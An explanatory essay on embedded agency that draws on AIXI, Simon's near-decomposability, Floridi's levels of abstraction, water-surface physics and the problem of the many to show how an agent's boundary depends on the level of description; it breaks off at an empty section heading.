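# How an agent's boundary depends on the level of description

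## What is an embedded agent, and why must its boundary be found?

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the world it acts on and reasons about. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. The term comes from the theory of rational agency, which asks how a system should choose its actions. By contrast, that theory usually models an agent as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for input and output between them. An agent modelled this way is called dualistic or, by some writers, "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

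A dualistic model has a boundary from the start, because whoever builds it must specify what the agent can observe and do. Nobody has specified this for a person or a robot. A further problem is that the same system can be described in many ways. A person is a collection of atoms, a collection of cells, a single body and perhaps a member of a firm. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of which variables to use and how fine-grained to make them, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings may differ from one level to another.

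### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the contrast through two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. His mind can hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can reach his brain, and he can treat himself as an indivisible, unchanging atom.

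The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step the agent sends out an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. AIXI considers every computable environment, each of them a program $q$, and one condition in its formula ties the program to the agent's experience:

$$U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$$

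The program $q$ runs on a universal computer $U$, takes the actions as input, and outputs the observations and rewards. It receives the actions only as input, and it cannot alter the process that picks them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", since nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy (the rule that takes it from past experience to its next action). Demski and Garrabrant add that AIXI is uncomputable while its environments are computable, so the agent is made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the world. AIXI is an extreme case of a common assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that single-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment,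 with well-defined channels between them.

Emmy has no controller. She lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and her decision is one more event in that world. Alexei experiments on his game from outside it, whereas any experiment of Emmy's is, in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "the universe poking itself". They give four marks of agents like her:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
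- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The distinguishing features of an embedded agent overlap. An agent can modify itself because it is made of parts that can be changed. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, in which case there is no simple account of where its outputs go.

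### Why the world supplies no boundary

We can't compare Emmy's size with the world's, or say that her thoughts are about herself, without already knowing which part of the world is Emmy. She has no input and output channels to mark her boundary, and her parts are like those of the rest of the world, so the two obvious ways of finding it don't work.

Defining the agent as whatever sits behind the screen and the controller works only if nothing passes between the agent and its environment except through those channels. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two cases where something else does. In one, a person eats a psychedelic mushroom, which changes the computations behind their thinking as well as their sensations. In the other, an agent drops an anvil on its own head. Neither event can happen in a dualistic model,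 because there the universe can affect the agent only through sensory information in an agreed format.

Listing a robot's channels as a camera and some motors is good enough for most purposes, but the list is incomplete, because heat and a technician with a screwdriver can also reach the computer behind the camera. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the general point that an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators are themselves a subset of the environment's state, and that the agent is "sensitive" to any state that changes how they work. Simulated agents usually have many features that the simulated world cannot affect. There can also be in-between cases, such as an agent that must gather some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or one that can lose a limb. Insulation from the environment is therefore a matter of degree, and so is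 any boundary based on it.

The other obvious way to find the boundary is to look at the material. This would work for AIXI, since the agent is the uncomputable part. It fails for a human being because, as Arbital's *Cartesian agent* observes, the atoms inside a human do not differ in type from the atoms outside. If something makes a carbon atom in Emmy's hand part of her, it must be how the atoms are related, such as which atoms influence which, what holds together over time, and where information flows. The proposals for finding boundaries try to measure relations of this kind.

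Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had met the same difficulty earlier, by way of the mathematics. They took an agent in the style of AIXI and moved it into its world in two stages. In the earlier stage the agent's code and memory sit in the environment, which can rewrite both, while a separate machine still runs the code. In the later stage the environment runs the code too. The value of an agent then becomes

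$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent at time $t$, $\rho$ gives the probabilities with which the environment produces that content from what went before, $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ weights one moment against another. The formula has no symbol for an action and none for an observation.

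To illustrate, Orseau and Ring use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern in it, the "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. Once the square and its surroundings begin to interact, Orseau and Ring write, "the boundary between them may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may also drift off its original cells. After the first moments, $\pi_t$ is best read as the contents of whatever part of the grid the utility function scores. Orseau and Ring list the location of the boundary among the questions that can be asked in their framework, but do not answer it.

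*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary of a set of cells in the Game of Life as the cells whose states, together with the set's own, determine the set's next state. For a single cell, these are its eight neighbours. Determining its state two steps ahead also requires the next ring, for 24 cells in all. Every finite set of cells has such a boundary because the rule is the same everywhere. A working machine has one, as does a patch of empty grid, or half the machine together with half the patch, so having a boundary in this sense is no evidence that a set of cells is an agent.

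Lewandowski and colleagues get closer by requiring that, over some number of steps, the cells that influence an automaton's internal state are exactly its input cells. They prove that such an automaton is equivalent to an agent that interacts with a partly hidden environment through observations and actions. However, their definition starts from an automaton whose cells are already labeled as input, output or internal, and the grid's rules do not specify those labels.

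Researchers disagree about how much of the dualistic picture to give up. Wyeth and Hutter study a halfway version, joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts with a single probability distribution, as though the same rules produced both. Joint AIXI keeps the old boundary, because its history is still divided into action positions and percept positions. It also fails, for some adversarially chosen sequences of actions, to learn an environment that merely echoes each action back. Wyeth and Hutter say that Orseau and Ring's fullest embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. This objection is fair, because a theory of agents needs some division between agent and world, and if the theory no longer assumes that division, it has to get it from somewhere else.

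Recent papers take two different approaches to where an agent's boundary should come from. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) searches for the boundary variables and the internal variables together. It requires that outside influence reach the inside only through the boundary variables, and it chooses the variables that make the system most physically efficient. The result depends on the scale of the description. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) is more permissive and allows many divisions of the same world. It represents each division as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. A corporation may be one agent at one level of description and many at another.

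Either attitude leaves three questions open. Which level of description should one use if the boundary falls in different places at different levels? What should one do if the boundary is blurred even at the chosen level? And can one define a self without listing its components or relying on an observer to pick it out? Both methods can fail, since a list of atoms goes out of date when the atoms change places, and an observer's label for a group of cells may reflect only the observer's interests.

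### States, information and interventions

The attempts to answer these questions share a small stock of concepts. A coin is enough to explain most of them.

A *state* is an assignment of a value to every variable in a description. In an example from *What is Information?* (Adami, 2016), a tossed coin has two states if only the face counts, and eight if one also records which of four quadrants, relative to north, the face points toward.

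A *coarse-graining* is a map that merges many detailed states into one less detailed state. For example, forgetting the quadrant reduces the coin's eight states to two. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-Graining*, describes this as smoothing over some of the fine detail in a microscopic description. Mathematicians often add a requirement. According to *Coarse graining*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the reduced description should have its own law of motion, so that merging and then stepping forward gives the same result as stepping forward and then merging. In symbols, $T'(R(s)) = R(T(s))$ for every state $s$, where $R$ is the merging map, $T$ the detailed law and $T'$ the reduced one.

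Suppose a machine turns the coin by one quadrant every minute and never flips it. The present face then determines the next one, so the face-only description is enough to predict future faces. If the machine instead flips the coin each time it leaves the fourth quadrant, the present face no longer determines the next one, and no law $T'$ for faces alone exists. The two cases merge the same states and differ only in their dynamics.

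*Entropy* measures how much one does not know about a state. If the possible states have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, or $\log_2 N$ for $N$ equally likely states. The coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit when only the face counts and 3 bits when the quadrant counts too. Adami adds that with a sensitive thermometer one could include the coin's temperature, then the states of its molecules and of the atoms in them. The entropy would grow each time, so a physical object has no definite entropy until someone specifies which variables matter.

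*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: $I(X{:}Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy left in $X$ once one knows $Y$. A photograph that shows the coin's face but hides its orientation cuts the entropy from 3 bits to 2, so it carries 1 bit about the coin. Adami holds that such differences in entropy are real, whereas entropy itself depends on the observer. But the differences may depend on the observer too, since somebody chose the variables. Anyone who hopes to find an agent's boundary by measuring information has to account for that choice.

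*Conditional independence* holds between $A$ and $B$, given $C$, when $\Pr(A \,\&\, B \mid C) = \Pr(A \mid C) \times \Pr(B \mid C)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) says that $C$ then "screens off" one from the other. Suppose two clerks each copy the face of the coin from the photograph and occasionally make a mistake. Their notes agree more often than chance would allow, but to someone who has seen the photograph, one clerk's note reveals nothing further about the other's. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, as the photograph screens off one note from the other. The entry also warns that screening off may fail when a variable is described more coarsely. If a quantity $Z$ is the common cause of $X$ and $Y$, we should not expect a coarser variable that records only whether $Z$ is high or low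 to screen $X$ off from $Y$, because $X$ may still hold information about the exact value of $Z$.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the causal structure alone. This differs from observing the variable's value. Stained fingers help predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing the stains off does not change the risk. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses this example to separate $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the probability of $Y$ after observing that $X$ is $x$, from $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$, its probability after setting $X$ to $x$. "Outside" here means outside the model, since an intervention must operate independently of the model's other variables. An experimenter who acts on an embedded agent belongs to the same world as the agent, so whether a given push is an intervention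 or part of the system's ordinary behaviour depends on where one has already drawn the agent's boundary.

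## Why does the boundary move when the level of description changes?

A description of a system uses a set of variables and, often implicitly, a timescale. Parts that affect one another strongly settle into a common state within that timescale, so one variable can represent them all as a single unit. Parts that affect one another only weakly remain separate units, but over a longer timescale these weak influences add up and more parts settle together. Describing the same system over a longer timescale therefore gives larger units, with boundaries in different places.

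### Heat in a building

The classic account of this is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which he considers systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He calls such a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in aggregate, through something like their average, and not on the details of what happens inside them.

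His example is a building whose outer walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms are good insulators but not perfect ones, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Simon gives no temperatures, but four cubicles in a row are enough to see the effect. Suppose they start at 24, 16, 12 and 8 degrees, with the first two in one room and the last two in another. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per minute for each degree of difference, and between the two middle cubicles, through the wall, at a rate of 0.01. If a dot marks the rate of change per minute, the temperatures obey

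$$\begin{aligned}
\dot T_1 &= T_2 - T_1 \\
\dot T_2 &= (T_1 - T_2) + 0.01\,(T_3 - T_2) \\
\dot T_3 &= (T_4 - T_3) + 0.01\,(T_2 - T_3) \\
\dot T_4 &= T_3 - T_4
\end{aligned}$$

Solving these equations gives the following temperatures.

| Time | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.00 | 16.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 minutes | 19.90 | 19.83 | 10.16 | 10.10 |
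| 300 minutes | 15.25 | 15.25 | 14.75 | 14.75 |

After 3 minutes, the cubicles in each room differ by less than 0.1 degrees, while the room averages differ by about 9.7 degrees. One thermometer per room is enough, so the units are rooms. After 300 minutes, the rooms differ by only about 0.5 degrees, so for most purposes one thermometer is enough for the whole building, and the building is the unit. Differences within a room halve about every 20 seconds, but differences between the rooms halve only about every 70 minutes, so the room is the natural unit for a long time.

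During that stretch, the room averages are also enough to predict how those averages will change, which mathematicians often require of a coarse-graining. The heat that crosses the wall depends on the temperatures of cubicles 2 and 3. At the start these differ by 4 degrees while the room averages differ by 10, so a law based only on the averages would give a flow two and a half times too large. After 3 minutes the same law is accurate to within 1 percent. Merging the cubicles into rooms therefore works very well for the next few hours, although it describes the first few seconds badly.

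Simon's point about aggregates is also easy to check. If the second room's cubicles start at 20 and 0 instead of 12 and 8, their average is still 10, and the first room's average changes by only about 0.02 degrees. If they start at 22 and 18, their average rises to 20, and the first room stays near 20 degrees instead of falling towards 15. The first room's temperature depends on the second room's average and hardly at all on how the heat is distributed among its cubicles.

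The outer walls are a boundary only because Simon stipulates that they let no heat through. If each cubicle lost heat to the street at a rate of 0.0001 per minute, the loss would be negligible over an afternoon. Over a month, the building would settle to the temperature of the street, so on that timescale the outer walls would no longer separate two units either.

### How weak is weak enough?

Simon divides a system into units by picking a small number, epsilon, and requiring that no interaction between different units be stronger than epsilon. In the building, any epsilon from 0.01 up to just under 1 gives the same two rooms. An epsilon below 0.01 gives one unit, the building, and an epsilon of 1 or more gives four cubicles. The grouping into rooms is robust because no rates in the building fall between 0.01 and 1. If the rates were spread evenly from strong to weak, each small change in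 epsilon could produce a different grouping.

Chemistry works in much the same way. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. Simon notes that if epsilon is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the units are molecules. If it is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds become parts of one larger unit. The small, tightly bound subsystems tend to vibrate faster than the larger systems, so choosing a timescale often means choosing epsilon as well.

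These units need not be physically compact. Simon proposes finding social groups by observing who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom, and he points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. In most physical and biological systems, though, parts that interact strongly are also close together, which may be why we expect a boundary to look like a skin or a wall.

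Not every system has units of this kind. Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all those one can think of, and that the economy is only a qualified case because consumption has strong links to most of its other parts. He still thinks such systems are common in nature, and he explains why with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts and must put down his work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls apart entirely, while Hora loses little because he builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things have time to form when they form through stable intermediate stages, and these stages survive as their subsystems.

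This suggests that many boundaries are in the world and not only in our descriptions. But Simon also allows that systems without such a structure might be too complicated for us to notice or understand, in which case the world would look more neatly divided than it is. He doesn't decide between the two explanations, though he thinks the evolutionary one is at least half the truth.

### Which variables make an agent?

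We can use near-decomposability to decide which parts to group into units, but not which of those units act. A room, for example, is a unit but not an agent. Identifying agents requires further criteria, which also depend on the level of description.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders have tried to make this dependence explicit. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) starts with the *observable*, a variable with a stated set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Height in feet and height in metres are different observables, even if both can take the same numbers as values. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone tasting a wine uses one set (bouquet, colour, acidity), and someone buying it uses another (maker, vintage, price).

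Some levels of description refine others. A traffic light has three possible states if one records its colour as red, amber or green, and many more if one records the wavelength. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so going from wavelength to colour is a coarse-graining. But two levels can also differ without either being a finer version of the other. For example, descriptions of a house's plumbing and its telephone wiring can have no observables in common.

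Floridi and Sanders then define an agent, at a given level of abstraction, as a system of states and transitions between them that meets three criteria:

- interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside;
- adaptability: the system can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, reaches these criteria by starting with a weaker definition, in which an agent is any system that produces an effect in its environment. An earthquake would qualify, so he concludes that the definition leaves out too much of what makes something an agent.

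Timescale matters here, as it did in the building example. A rock watched for ten seconds from ten metres away is not interactive. Over a day it is, because it absorbs and releases heat, and over a long enough period it also erodes.

Autonomy depends on which causes the description includes. One of Floridi's examples is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure underneath vibrates in a way that may lead to cracks. If we observe only the paint's electrical properties, they seem to change by themselves, but only because the description has no variable for the vibrations. At this level, the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If we also observe the vibrations, Floridi counts the paint as an agent. If we add a model of how the paint works, we can see that the input determines every change, and the paint no longer counts as an agent.

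The fullest example is a machine for playing noughts and crosses. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes how he first built it from matchboxes and coloured beads and later simulated it on a computer. In Floridi's account, the machine has 304 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the beads in each box stand for the available moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator removes each bead picked if the machine lost, replaces it with two if the game was a draw, and replaces it with four if the machine won. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes, and eventually the machine never loses.

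Floridi describes this machine at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees the machine respond to the opponent and make moves that the position doesn't determine, so at this level it is interactive and autonomous. It isn't adaptable, because one game is too short to show learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its choice of moves improve, so at this level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the manual finds that the "learning" consists of adding and removing beads by a fixed rule, so at this level the machine isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

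The machine is the same in all three cases, but the line between its state and its rules moves. The tournament spectator can't see the bead counts, so when they change, the rule for choosing moves seems to change. For someone who can look inside the boxes, the bead counts are part of the state, and the rule that updates them never varies. Given enough detail about the brain, a human player's learning might also look like a change of state under fixed laws. Floridi raises a similar worry, that if finding a level at which the designer explains the behaviour were enough to disqualify a machine, neuroscience might one day disqualify us.

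*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues against treating the user's view as sufficient. It separates what the user sees from what the designer sees, and considers programs that run on a table of instructions they cannot modify. One can tell such a program apart from a human being at the designer's level, so the paper holds that the program is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. This is a good reason to prefer the designer's level when assigning blame, but less clearly a reason to prefer it when predicting the program's next move.

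The example also takes a boundary for granted. Matchboxes cannot draw beads, so a person has to follow the manual. Floridi treats the boxes and the manual as the system and leaves the person out, but one could equally well include the person. The three criteria apply only after somebody has chosen what counts as the system.

### Abstraction, organisation and explanation

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi distinguishes three things that people call levels, to try to block the conclusion that we can put boundaries wherever we like. A level of organisation is supposed to be part of the system's structure. A level of explanation reflects somebody's purpose, as when a student and a teacher approach the same exam question differently. A level of abstraction is a set of observables.

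In the building, the walls and the rates at which they pass heat belong to its organisation. Hanging one thermometer in each room, rather than one in each cubicle, is a choice of level of abstraction. Whether the question is about the next minute or the next day is a matter of explanation. The boundary around a room depends on all three. The walls make it possible to treat the room as a unit, the thermometer gives a single reading for the whole room, and whether that is accurate enough depends on the question.

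Floridi objects that earlier theories confuse levels of analysis with levels of organisation. The neuroscientist David Marr, for example, proposed analysing an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, by which procedure, and in what physical form. According to Floridi, Marr assumes that these are the right levels because they match the system's real organisation, but doesn't argue that they do. Floridi thinks that levels of organisation, understood as layers of reality, are probably untenable. The building example doesn't require that stronger claim, since one can doubt that reality comes in layers and still accept that some walls let through a hundred times more heat than others.

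Floridi also denies that "anything goes" once people have declared their level, because some levels make better use of the available data and are better for explanation and prediction. After 3 minutes, a thermometer that reports the average of cubicles 1 and 2 is within 0.05 degrees of both. One that averages cubicles 1 and 3 reads about 15 degrees, which is more than 4 degrees from either. Both averages are legitimate observables, but only the room average (cubicles 1 and 2) is a good estimate of the temperature in each cubicle.

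### Is agenthood too cheap?

Even so, a great many things count as agents under these criteria. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca gives the example of an octopus's tentacle. The tentacles contain about three fifths of the animal's nervous system. When an octopus fetches an object, the nerves in the tentacle determine where the tentacle bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The tentacle also stores patterns of movement that it probably acquired through repeated contact with its surroundings. It therefore seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Yet Figà-Talamanca argues that it isn't an agent, because we can make sense of what it does only by reference to the whole octopus. He thinks the same is true of AI systems, whose behaviour makes sense only in relation to the people who use them or to the wider system they operate in.

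For Floridi and Sanders, a system meets the three criteria only at a given level of description. Figà-Talamanca's reading of the criteria as internal properties that make something an agent however it is described is therefore not quite accurate. But the difficulty remains, because the tentacle qualifies at one level and the criteria don't rule out using that level.

One of Floridi and Sanders's own examples makes it even easier to qualify as an agent. They write that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous if one ignores gravity and air resistance, adaptive once one includes air resistance, and interactive once one also observes the whistling sound it makes in the air. If the pendulum still counts as autonomous after these additions, it meets all three criteria for agenthood.

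Floridi and Sanders accept that their approach widens the class of agents. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) describes this as the approach's main "cost", which they accept because it lets them discuss the actions of animals, organisations and software without first settling whether these have minds. Floridi later replied that people always choose a level for a reason, that they have to justify this reason, and that critics who dislike the result should propose a better level. He also denies that relativity to a level makes the result subjective, since describing water by its chemical composition doesn't make it H₂O only for the person describing it. This leaves open whether relativity to a level still depends on an observer.

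Knowing what we want to predict or explain helps us decide where to draw the boundary in an octopus. To predict where a tentacle will bend in the next second, we may only need to describe that tentacle. To explain why it is carrying a crab towards the mouth, we have to include the rest of the animal, because the crab feeds the whole octopus. This gives us two agents for two purposes, but it doesn't settle whether either level is privileged.

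It is also hard to reconcile with Floridi's treatment of the earthquake. He rejected the weaker definition because earthquakes "can hardly count as agents", which appeals to what we already think an agent is. If that intuition is enough to rule out earthquakes, then someone who has the same intuition about pendulums and severed tentacles has the same kind of reason to ask for a fourth criterion.

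## What does it mean for a boundary to be diffuse?

A boundary may be blurred even after we choose a level of description, and people use the word "blurred" for three different situations. A drop of water thins out into vapour over a short distance, so its edge is physically gradual. The word "cloud" is vague, because nobody has specified how sparse the droplets must be before they stop belonging to the cloud. A pond under snow has a shoreline, but nobody can see where it is.

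These cases differ in what would remove the blur. Clearing away the snow would reveal the shoreline. A rule about droplet density would settle where the cloud ends, without anyone learning anything new about the weather. But neither knowledge nor a rule would make the drop's edge less gradual, since even an exact description of the drop would include the thinning.

In *Many, but almost one*, David Lewis (1999) arrives at much the same three ideas when he tries to imagine an object that is vague in itself. He can picture many precise objects at once, one object whose exact extent is secret, or something that fades with distance like a spot of light. He concludes that none of these is a picture of a vague object, because each replaces the vagueness with something precise. Even the spot of light has an exact brightness at every point. So a gradual edge doesn't prove that the world itself is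 vague.

### The edge of a water drop

At the surface of water at room temperature, the density falls from that of a liquid to that of a vapour within a few ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. Physicists measure the surface's roughness, which is roughly the standard deviation of its height, by reflecting X-rays off it. For water, the roughness is about 3 Å. If the heights follow a bell curve, the average density falls from 90 to 10 percent of the liquid's over about 8 Å.

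Vaknin, Bu and colleagues (2009), in *Thermally excited capillary waves at vapor/liquid interfaces of water-alcohol mixtures*, attribute most of the roughness to capillary waves, which are tiny ripples caused by heat. They use the formula

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \frac{k_B T}{2\pi\gamma}\,\ln\frac{q_{\max}}{q_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the measured roughness, $T$ the temperature, $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant and $\gamma$ the surface tension. The roughness that would remain without ripples, $\sigma_0$, is about 1.5 Å, close to the length of a chemical bond. The wavenumbers $q_{\max}$ and $q_{\min}$ ($2\pi$ divided by the wavelength) belong to the shortest and longest ripples that count.

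Which ripples count as roughness depends partly on the instrument. For methanol, Vaknin and colleagues found a roughness of 4.9 Å with a narrow detector slit and 4.55 Å with a slit three times as wide. The wider slit raises $q_{\min}$, which excludes more of the long ripples. By the formula, this should lower $\sigma^2$ by about 3.2 Å², and the measured drop is 3.3 Å². The edge's thickness therefore depends on the resolution, but only weakly. For water, counting every ripple up to a millimetre long still gives a roughness of less than 4 Å. The profile is also smooth partly because it is an average, and a description that followed each ripple would have a thinner edge.

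One can ignore this profile in many calculations. In 1878 the American physicist Gibbs, in *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances*, replaced the thin film between two fluids with an imaginary sharp surface, now known as the Gibbs dividing surface. In this imaginary system, the liquid and the vapour each keep their full density right up to the surface. One assigns any difference between the real system and the imaginary one, positive or negative, to the surface as an "excess".

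The position of the surface is largely a convention. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, allows any convenient position if the real interface is flat or only slightly curved. Suppose the surface starts where the excess of water is zero. Moving it 1 Å towards the vapour adds a layer to the imaginary liquid, so the real system now has about 3 fewer molecules per square nanometre than the imaginary one. The number of molecules in the real system has not changed.

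The choice matters more for smaller drops. For a drop with a radius of 1 millimetre, moving the surface by 1 Å changes the radius by one part in ten million. For a radius of 10 Å, the same move changes the radius by a tenth and the volume by about a third. IUPAC warns that the definitions become ambiguous when the radius approaches the size of a molecule. A useful measure of blur is therefore the width of the edge relative to the size of the object. For boundaries defined by information, the measure is leakage, in bits.

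### The problem of the many

A gradual edge causes a different kind of trouble when we try to count objects. Peter Unger and Peter Geach published versions of this puzzle in 1980, and Geach's concerned a cat called Tibbles. In Lewis's retelling, Tibbles is shedding, and some of her hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of her. The same is true of many atoms at the surface of her skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* states the puzzle, for a cloud, as a set of claims that each seem true but cannot all be. For Tibbles, they are:

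1. There is a cat on the mat.
2. There is at most one cat on the mat.
3. Several different collections of atoms have an equally good claim to make up the cat.
4. The atoms in each of these collections make up an object.
5. Different collections make up different objects.
6. If one of these objects is a cat, they all are.
7. Any cat consists of some collection of atoms.
8. If two different objects on the mat are both cats, there are at least two cats on the mat.

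Suppose one of the collections makes up a cat. Another collection, which differs by a single atom, makes up a different object that is also a cat. Then there are at least two cats on the mat, which contradicts the second claim.

There are far more than two candidates. Each borderline atom can be in or out, so $n$ borderline atoms give $2^n$ candidates, and ten atoms give 1,024. Geach considered a cat with 1,000 hairs and counted 1,001 cats, the whole animal plus one for each hair left out. If any combination of hairs may be missing, there are more than $10^{301}$.

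The sixth claim makes many candidates count as many cats. Geach defended it by imagining that someone plucks out one hair. What remains is clearly a cat, and plucking a hair doesn't create a cat, so the cat minus that hair must have been a cat all along. Lewis replies that it was only part of a cat and became the whole of one. This answers Geach, but it doesn't help when the hairs are loose, because then nothing settles which candidate is the whole cat.

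In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger stresses that the puzzle doesn't rely on a slippery slope from good candidates to poor ones. Two candidates for being a cloud may differ only in that one includes a droplet on the far left and the other includes one on the far right. They have the same number of droplets and may have the same mass and volume. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*, notes that Unger's original puzzle concerned the boundaries of objects, and that Lewis altered it by bringing in vagueness. A cloud's gradual edge gives us many candidates, and because the word "cloud" is vague, we have no rule for choosing among them.

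### What if the object can think?

The most drastic reply is that there are no cats. Unger once argued for this view and applied it to people, including himself, though he now treats his own existence as undeniable. The view leaves a theory of agents with nobody to make choices. Even if particles could think and choose together without making up a person, it would still be unclear which particles do so.

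Others accept that there are very many cats. This is odd, but fairly harmless if the objects only sit or digest. When Unger eats a piece of chocolate, whether there is one digestion or billions of overlapping ones seems to him little more than a choice of words, but he finds it incredible that billions of people in his chair are tasting the chocolate. He finds it even harder to believe that billions of people are making choices there. Suppose someone is about equally inclined to picture a horse, a cat or a dog. If billions of people were choosing independently, we would expect them to choose different animals, but they share almost all of one brain and so always choose the same one.

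The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Hud Hudson. When a person called Charlie raises her arm, the millions of people who overlap with her must raise theirs too, so it seems that at most one of them acts freely. This argument treats the millions as separate deciders, but they share a single process of deciding and differ only in skin cells that play no part in it. That is a reason to count agents by their processes of deciding and not by their atoms.

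Lewis has two ways of keeping the number of cats at one. The first is *supervaluation*, which treats a sentence as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each way of making "cat" precise picks out exactly one candidate, so it is true that there is one cat, although no candidate is definitely the cat. Lewis admits that this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse but no particular horse. It is more peculiar for a person, because there would be exactly one thinker in the chair, but which object it was would depend on how we made a word precise, and whether something thinks doesn't seem to depend on anyone's vocabulary.

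His other method is to count nearly identical things as one. Someone who crosses two roads where they have merged can say they crossed one road, and cats that differ by a few hairs can likewise count as one cat. This works well for predicting what an agent will do, since the candidates all behave alike. Strictly speaking, though, there are still many thinkers, so this method doesn't answer Unger.

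Counting by near-identity also fails when the candidates differ by more than a few atoms. Lewis's example is a house that may or may not include its attached garage, and he uses supervaluation for that case. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa, 2014) argues that the counting approach is enough without supervaluation, provided we count only things that don't overlap. But three routes to the office may share a driveway and still be three routes. C. S. Sutton's amendment, also described in the encyclopedia, is to judge overlap by the roles things play rather than by how much material they share. This fits Charlie's case, since a few skin cells make no difference to her role as a decider.

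Some philosophers treat vagueness as ignorance. They think there is a fact about exactly which atoms make up the cat, but nobody can know it. On this view there is only one thinker, and it has a sharp boundary, but it is hard to explain why the boundary falls at one atom and not the next. Lewis objects that no secret fact could settle where the boundary falls, because we never decided how the answer would depend on secret facts.

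Peter van Inwagen proposes that parthood comes in degrees, so that a loose atom might be part of a cat to degree 0.7. This describes shedding well, but Hudson points out that it increases the number of candidates for being the cat. If an atom could be in, out or half in, ten borderline atoms would give 59,049 candidates instead of 1,024, and a continuous scale would give infinitely many. Van Inwagen says that the other candidates don't exist. He must then explain why atoms with one assignment of degrees make up a thinker, while atoms with a slightly different assignment make up nothing.

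Unger suggests taking dualism seriously, with all the overlapping brains together producing a single non-physical mind. There would then be only one experiencer, but this solution doesn't work for an embedded agent, which is by definition a physical part of its world.

### Conventional and physical boundaries

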